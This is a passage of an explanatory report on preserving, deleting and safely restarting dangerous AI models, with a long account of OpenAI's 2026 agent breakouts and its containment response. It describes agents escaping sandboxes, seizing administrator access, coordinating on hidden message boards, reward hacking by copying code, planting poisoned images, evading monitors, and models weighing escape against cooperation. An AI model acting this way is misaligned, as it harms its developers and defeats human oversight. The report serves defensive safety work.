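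Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. After the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review and post. Anthropic makes no such commitment for other models. Opus 3 dates from March 2024 and is far weaker than current systems, so the decision is a poor guide to what the company would do with a model it considered dangerous.

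Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's promise went further than anything he had seen from other labs, though he wanted more done to preserve access. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the welfare of digital minds, welcomes the precedent but considers the argument that storage directly helps models weaker and more philosophically difficult than it may first appear.

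A stored file does nothing, so if a model has interests, storing its weights may not serve them unless someone eventually runs the model again. It is also unclear whose interests count, because thousands of separate conversations use the same weights and most end long before the model retires. Still, keeping the weights sealed leaves open the possibility of treating the model better once people understand more about it, without running a dangerous model now.

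### Preservation as a bargain

Some writers on AI safety want developers to keep misaligned models, whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions, so that humans can offer them a reason to cooperate. Suppose such a model can either try to escape or cooperate, for instance by helping researchers learn to detect others like it. If the developer deletes every misaligned model it finds, a model that cooperates will still be deleted, so even a small chance of escape looks better. A promise to keep the model and reward it later, when that is safe, could persuade it to cooperate.

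Let q be the chance that an escape succeeds and k the chance that the developer keeps its promise. Let r be the value of the promised reward to the model, as a fraction of the value of a successful escape. If a failed escape and a broken promise are both worth nothing, the model does better by cooperating when

k × r > q

With a 5% chance of escape and a 20% chance that the developer keeps its word, the reward has to be worth more than a quarter as much to the model as escaping. Such a reward would take few resources to provide if the model had modest goals, such as keeping one computer running undisturbed. It would probably be impossible to provide if the model wanted as many resources as it could get, because anything humans could safely offer would be worth almost nothing compared with escaping.

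A promise of future reward for cooperating would work only if the model believed it and cared about a copy restarted years later on different hardware. The developer could reward only models that had cooperated, since a model that expected the same reward after a failed escape would have little to lose by trying. Storing copies also creates a risk, because a model might help a more capable AI take over in the hope of being restored from storage. The argument for rewarding cooperation is theoretical, and at most it supports keeping the model's weights in sealed storage, since the reward comes later.

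### The risk in every stored copy

As long as the weights exist, someone can steal them or the developer can decide to use them again. If a sealed archive has a 0.5% chance of leaking each year, the chance that it leaks within 20 years is about 10%. At 1% a year, it is about 18%. A promise to keep the weights for the company's lifetime could easily last that long.

The harm from a leak probably shrinks over time. Open models may catch up with a closed one in less than a year, after which a thief would have little reason to steal its weights. The case for deletion is therefore strongest in the first year or so, but that is also when investigators and courts are most likely to need the model.

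Deletion also protects against the developer's own later decisions. A sealed model is a finished product that the company has already paid for. New managers can reverse the decision to seal it, and may be tempted to when a competitor launches something better. If the model had been deleted, they would have to pay for more training first.

### A withheld model that remained a starting point

A company can still use a model internally after cancelling its release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

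OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1, but *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the company will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, the weights from before post-training, while it works on the faults. This is sensible if post-training caused them. LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had become less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Post-training can shape habits like these, so another round might correct them. But if the base model contributed to the faults, more post-training might only make them harder to see.

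OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the cancellation. The company's stated plan suggests that the two versions share a base, although Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not confirm this. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company in that position has strong reasons to reuse expensive weights, though none of this shows that OpenAI rushed. Jackson notes that some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Investors also showed signs of disliking talk of safety problems, which gives OpenAI a reason to avoid another failure.

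Jain said that development has to be safe inside the company too, but that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A model could therefore fail the test for release and still be acceptable for internal work. This gap matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

Deleting only the finished GPT-6.1 weights would achieve fairly little. OpenAI could use the base model, post-training data and code to produce a very similar model for much less than the cost of starting again.

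### How to delete a model

Deleting a file in the usual way often removes only the record of where it is stored. The data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. For a working magnetic disk, overwriting the entire drive once is normally enough. Solid-state drives are harder to clear because they move data around to spread the wear, and parts of an old file can survive in spare areas that ordinary software can't reach. The drive's built-in erase command should clear these areas, and shredding the drive makes certain the data is gone.

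A developer that rents cloud storage can't destroy the disks itself, so it has to rely on the provider to erase them. The provider may keep deleted files for days or weeks in case a customer deleted them by mistake. Deleting a file from a backup tape can also be difficult, because it may mean rewriting or destroying the whole tape.

Destroying the encryption key avoids much of this work. If one master key protects every copy of the weights, destroying it makes them all unreadable at once, including backups in a distant vault. The developer also has to destroy any backups of the master key and any unencrypted copies of the data key it protects. Each model family should have its own master key, because destroying a shared one would make other models unreadable too.

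Destroying the encryption keys has no effect on unencrypted copies. Staff have to clear the weights from server memory and local caches, and erase any disk where a researcher once saved them unencrypted. Partners that hosted the model also have to delete their copies, and a written confirmation may be the only evidence the developer gets. A useful final check is to have a team that took no part in the deletion try to restore the model from backups, since success would show that a usable copy remains.

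The developer needs to decide separately what to do with derivative models. A compressed or fine-tuned version may retain most of the original's abilities and will still work after the original is deleted. A fine-tuning add-on could recreate the dangerous version if the developer keeps the base model. Models trained on the deleted model's answers will also remain, and the developer would have to test them to decide whether they share its faults. Dealing with derivatives gets harder the longer a model has been in use, because more products may depend on them.

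### Barnett's case that nobody can verify it

A developer that deleted every copy of a model would still struggle to prove it. Barnett considers a case in which a rival government wants proof that a catastrophically dangerous model no longer exists. Even an honest state might be unable to convince its rival, because training produces many copies and the developer has access to the hardware. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and classes the development of such a model as almost impossible to reverse. The definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes weaker models that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm, so proof that the finished model was deleted might not satisfy a rival if the developer kept a capable base model.

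Several measures could provide part of the proof.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors witness the destruction of disks and keys | Those disks and keys are gone | Copies held elsewhere |
| Tamper-proof logs throughout training | What happened to every recorded copy | Weights extracted through a chip's physical signals |
| Staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Whether anyone questioned reports a hidden copy | A secret shared by very few people |
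| Monitoring of inference | Whether known data centres are running the model | Small clusters that nobody monitors |
| Inspectors confirm that chips have no power | Those chips are running nothing | Chips at undisclosed sites |

Barnett proposes the interviews and whistleblower protections for tracking AI research, but they would also suit a search for hidden copies. Cutting the power is a last resort because it also stops all the harmless work on those chips.

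How much these measures help depends on how suspicious the outsider was to begin with. Suppose the measures together would reveal 80% of hidden copies, and they find nothing. By the formula given earlier for a theft check, a regulator who thought there was a 1% chance of a hidden copy would now put it at 0.2%. A rival government that started at 30% would still put it at about 8%. The regulator might reasonably accept that result, but the rival might not if the model could help build weapons.

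Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The precedent is better evidence that inspections can work in general than that they can prove a model was deleted, because a missile is much harder to hide than a disk holding 1 TB of weights.

Barnett argues that a catastrophically dangerous model should at a minimum lead to monitoring of the developer's inference and continued surveillance for theft, and that governments would do better to prevent its training. This is persuasive for an agreement between distrustful states, but it doesn't make deletion pointless. Sealing has the same verification problem as deletion, since outsiders can't confirm that a sealed copy is the only one. Even an unverifiable deletion removes copies that a thief could steal or a new manager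 could restart.

### When each choice is defensible

Keeping a dangerous model in use is defensible if the developer has traced the fault to something it can change, such as missing safeguards or a late stage of training, and tests support that explanation. A retained base model needs the same protection as the version the developer withheld, because most of the training needed to recreate that version is already done. The money already spent on training is not a safety reason to keep using either model.

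Sealing makes sense while there is a specific reason to keep the model, such as an investigation, a lawsuit, a suspected theft or a promise to preserve it. The developer should keep as few copies as that reason allows and set a date to review the decision. It could also divide the encryption key into five shares, any three of which open the file, so that losing two would not make the model unreadable. If the developer held two shares and independent custodians held the other three, the developer couldn't relaunch the model alone. The custodians couldn't either, as long as they had no access to the encrypted file.

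Deletion is the better choice once those reasons no longer apply and a theft could still cause severe harm, especially if the developer can't protect the weights from the attackers most likely to want them. The developer should also delete any base model, checkpoints and derivatives that would make the dangerous version easy to recreate. If a stolen copy may already exist, the developer should first save what it needs to recognise that copy and defend against it. A company that has promised to preserve its models should decide in advance whether the promise covers one this dangerous, and publish any exception before using it.

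## Restarting a system that has been shut down

A developer that keeps a sealed model may later want to run it again. Even if the model stays sealed, the developer will usually want to resume the work around it. In both cases, the developer has to restore something, such as an earlier checkpoint, a clean server or a saved agent. Restoring any of these returns it to an earlier state but changes nothing else.

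| What the developer restores | What returns to an earlier state | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| An older checkpoint | What the model has learned | The servers, files and credentials around it |
| A rebuilt server or service | Software, settings and stored files | What the model has learned |
| An agent's snapshot | Its notes, task and working files | Messages it sent, accounts it created and files it left on other machines |

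An older checkpoint helps only if the fault arose after the developer saved it.

### Clean servers, same model

OpenAI's restart in early July 2026 changed the servers but not the model. After agents took over the company's package service, responders brought a rebuilt version online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. They had removed the login details that agents shared, blocked the route to administrator access and limited the requests agents could make. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the rebuild cleared the agents' message board as a side effect. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Six minutes after midnight, agents reached the public internet through a different weakness, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

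OpenAI had trained the internal research model during the earlier breach, while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. Some of that training rewarded the wrong behaviour. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that rewards like this turn a breakout into a learned habit. The habit is in the weights, so rebuilding a server can't remove it.

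The evaluation's 898 tasks hadn't changed either. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board. The restart therefore gave the same model the same unsolved tasks and plenty of time to look for a way around them. OpenAI's findings don't show how much each factor mattered. Running an earlier checkpoint on the same tasks would help to separate their effects.

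One possible warning came on 6 July, less than 12 hours after the rebuilt service went online, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI does not say who made them. They may have been harmless tests by responders, but if agents made them, the behaviour had continued after the rebuild and was visible a day before the evaluations resumed.

### A new model, old files

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model became administrators again by using old files that earlier agents had left behind. These included a signing key and the means to unlock and use it. The new agents didn't need any memory of the first breach, because the earlier agents had already done the difficult work.

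A developer that locks a dangerous model and replaces it with another could therefore suffer much the same intrusion again, but only if the replacement uses what it finds, which a better-behaved model might not do. Some agents that came across the July message board recognised the hacking as wrong and refused to join in.

A restart can also activate leftover files. From 9 July, agents tried to replace a trusted software image, the template from which a server starts a container, with one they controlled. They placed their version in the package service's cache. If OpenAI had then created or restarted one of the evaluation's target machines, the machine could have run the agents' version automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

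### Counting what outlasts a reset

In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) tried to count the ways an agent's state can survive a reset that clears the text the agent is working from but leaves its weights unchanged. Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool its harness offered in one session and classify each by its effects. The agent listed 143 tools with ten kinds of effect. Six kinds, covering 66 tools, leave something that a reset doesn't erase.

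| What the agent does | Tools | What remains after a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a code repository or an outside service, or publishes something | 46 | The change or publication |
| Sends a message | 10 | The message, in someone else's hands |
| Schedules a task | 4 | An instruction that wakes the agent later |
| Starts another agent | 6 | The other agent |

The agent can schedule messages to itself, so a responder who finds the agent idle during a shutdown may wrongly conclude that it has stopped for good.

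Takashita also found that removing the tools for reaching the network would close none of the six channels. That result depends partly on how the inventory labels the tools. Sending a message or changing an outside service normally uses a network too, so disconnecting the system from every network would close more channels than removing only the tools labelled "network".

The evidence is thin. It comes from one session with one agent, which judged its tools from their descriptions. Nobody observed a reset, and the inventory doesn't cover the permission system that approves or refuses individual actions. Another harness could give quite different numbers. The six channels are more useful as a checklist for responders than as a measurement of agents in general.

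### Choosing a checkpoint

Choosing the last checkpoint from before the trouble began requires knowing when it began, which can be hard to determine. In OpenAI's case, agents posted their first message on the package service on 12 May, but they had written a file there as early as 20 April. OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of training in which agents had an approved tool for working together. A checkpoint from before the first message could therefore already have the tendency to send such messages.

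Testing checkpoints is a better way to choose one than going by date. The developer can put checkpoints from different points in training into the same tempting situation and choose one from before the bad behaviour becomes more frequent. If the behaviour increases steadily, the developer can test the middle checkpoint, discard half the range and repeat, which would find the turning point among 100 checkpoints in about seven rounds.

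OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that would suit this purpose. It uses the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July breach and adds honeypots, decoy targets that a model can attack instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

How reassuring a clean result is depends on the number of tests. If a model passes every one and the tests are independent, statisticians use a rule of thumb for the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

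highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

After 300 clean tests, the model might still fail 1% of the time. This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. In July, agents often reasoned about how the evaluation would score them, so a model might leave a decoy alone because it recognises it.

If only a very early checkpoint passes, the developer will have to train it further, and the old training tasks could bring the fault back. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The developer needs to have graders like these in place before it resumes training.

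### Rebuilding before issuing new credentials

The systems around the model should be restored from sources that the agents couldn't have changed. The compromised service's own cache is unsafe, as is any backup made after the intrusion began, which may have happened well before the first response. Agents gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June, nine days before responders took it offline. A backup made during that time could have restored the agents' accounts along with the service.

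Removing a service may be safer than repairing it. OpenAI repaired its package service, but agents got out through it again. The company then blocked sandboxed research work from using the service and later removed it from that environment.

Responders should revoke old credentials immediately but issue new ones only after the rebuild, since an intruder on an old server could read the replacements. They also need to look for long-lived credentials, which can remain valid through several restarts. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. Later attempts to gain administrator rights failed, but an agent could still find another use for a token during that year.

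### Adding copies in stages

The first copies should be few, with no internet access and no way to contact each other. They also need narrow permissions. Removing tools by name may not achieve that, and withholding credentials is a firmer limit. The agent in Takashita's inventory had a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the agent types. The shell could still produce five of the ten kinds of effect after every other tool for producing them was removed. It couldn't produce the other five because it lacked the necessary credentials.

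The developer can use the rule of thumb for clean tests to decide how quickly to add copies. If every run in one stage is clean, the number of failures that could still plausibly occur in the next is:

plausible failures in the next stage ≈ 3 × (runs in the next stage ÷ runs in this stage)

Increasing the number of runs tenfold could allow about 30 failures, while doubling it could allow about six, whether the first stage had 50 runs or 5,000. These estimates assume that the runs are independent. In July they were not, because one agent's discovery quickly became available to the others, which is a good reason to keep the early copies apart.

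An agent that can start other agents can undo a cautious plan. Takashita models this as a branching process, the mathematics used for family trees and epidemics:

new agents per agent = attempts to start one × share of attempts approved

A population of agents eventually dies out if each agent starts an average of one other agent or fewer, and may keep growing if the average is higher. Suppose each agent tries to start eight others. If a reviewer approves one request in ten, each agent starts 0.8 others on average. If the reviewer approves one in five, the average is 1.6, and the population can grow without limit even though the reviewer refuses 80% of requests. In Takashita's simulations with eight attempts per agent, no population reached 100,000 agents at an average of 0.9, but 21% did at 1.1.

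A cap on the total number of starts limits the population even when the average is above 1. In simulations with an average of 2, a cap of 4,096 kept every population below 100,000, which was guaranteed because 4,096 starts can't produce 100,000 agents. A cap is still good practice because it doesn't rely on anyone judging each request correctly. The formula also assumes that the reviewer decides each request independently, but a real system might keep a record of its earlier refusals to the same agent.

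### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before restarting the system, the developer should write down which events will trigger another shutdown. Suitable triggers include an attempt to reach a forbidden address, a message between agents that are supposed to work alone, an unexpected administrator account, and the loss of the monitoring signal. Any of these should stop every copy, because the other copies have the same weights and may be about to do the same thing. The people responsible should then go back to choosing a checkpoint, unless they can show that the checkpoint was not the cause.

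The stop mechanism needs its own test. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment in September.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI now uses to stop models. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model requests permission from Control Room before producing an answer. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model stops within 35 seconds. The delay comes from servers briefly storing earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to eliminate it. A monitoring model can also trigger a stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers. This already applied to frontier research at the time of the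 report, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

Any job that uses a model as an agent also needs an approved safety case, an argument that the job is safe to run. The company can refuse a restart by withholding approval. Control Room can stop only software that requests its permission, but OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running outside the system.

Close monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored. A developer that wants to restart quickly may be tempted to save money by monitoring less, so the approval to restart should include a budget for monitoring.

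### How OpenAI restarted after July and September

OpenAI moved much more slowly after the breach of Hugging Face than it had on 7 July. It first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks. Work on safety and alignment moved to the new, more secure environments first.

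Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the biggest planned training runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August but was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. These restarts did not mean that the locked model behind the breach was running again, and the evaluation involved was still disabled in late August.

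On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked this pause to other behaviour by agents, but OpenAI later attributed it to the September escape.

| | After the July breach | After the September escape |
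|---|---|---|
| Length of pause | Two weeks for models intended for release, longer for the largest run | 11 days |
| Order of restart | Limited code execution, then job by job | Training and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October |
| Internet access | Blocked for high-risk work, case by case for other research | Barred |
| Testing | Attacks on the hardened research systems | Teams of AI agents trying to break out |

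The staged restart did not prevent another escape in September, but it may have made that escape easier to catch. According to The Insider, a monitoring model detected it. In July, agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that led to the lockdown.

The tests before the October restart found serious problems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its test agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had been strengthening these environments since July, and it was right to test them again instead of relying on that work. It repaired the weaknesses before restarting. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but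 this does not rule out a more difficult route.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed several new vulnerabilities found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the organisations had not verified the fixes. Production safeguards protect products, so this assurance may not cover everything that matters in a research environment. Ideally, an outside reviewer would confirm such fixes before a restart.

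The September pause is over, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general suspension of releases by 24 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI says its new safety requirements may delay some launches. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the progress of the most powerful systems until people can reliably control them, but the company has not committed to such a limit.
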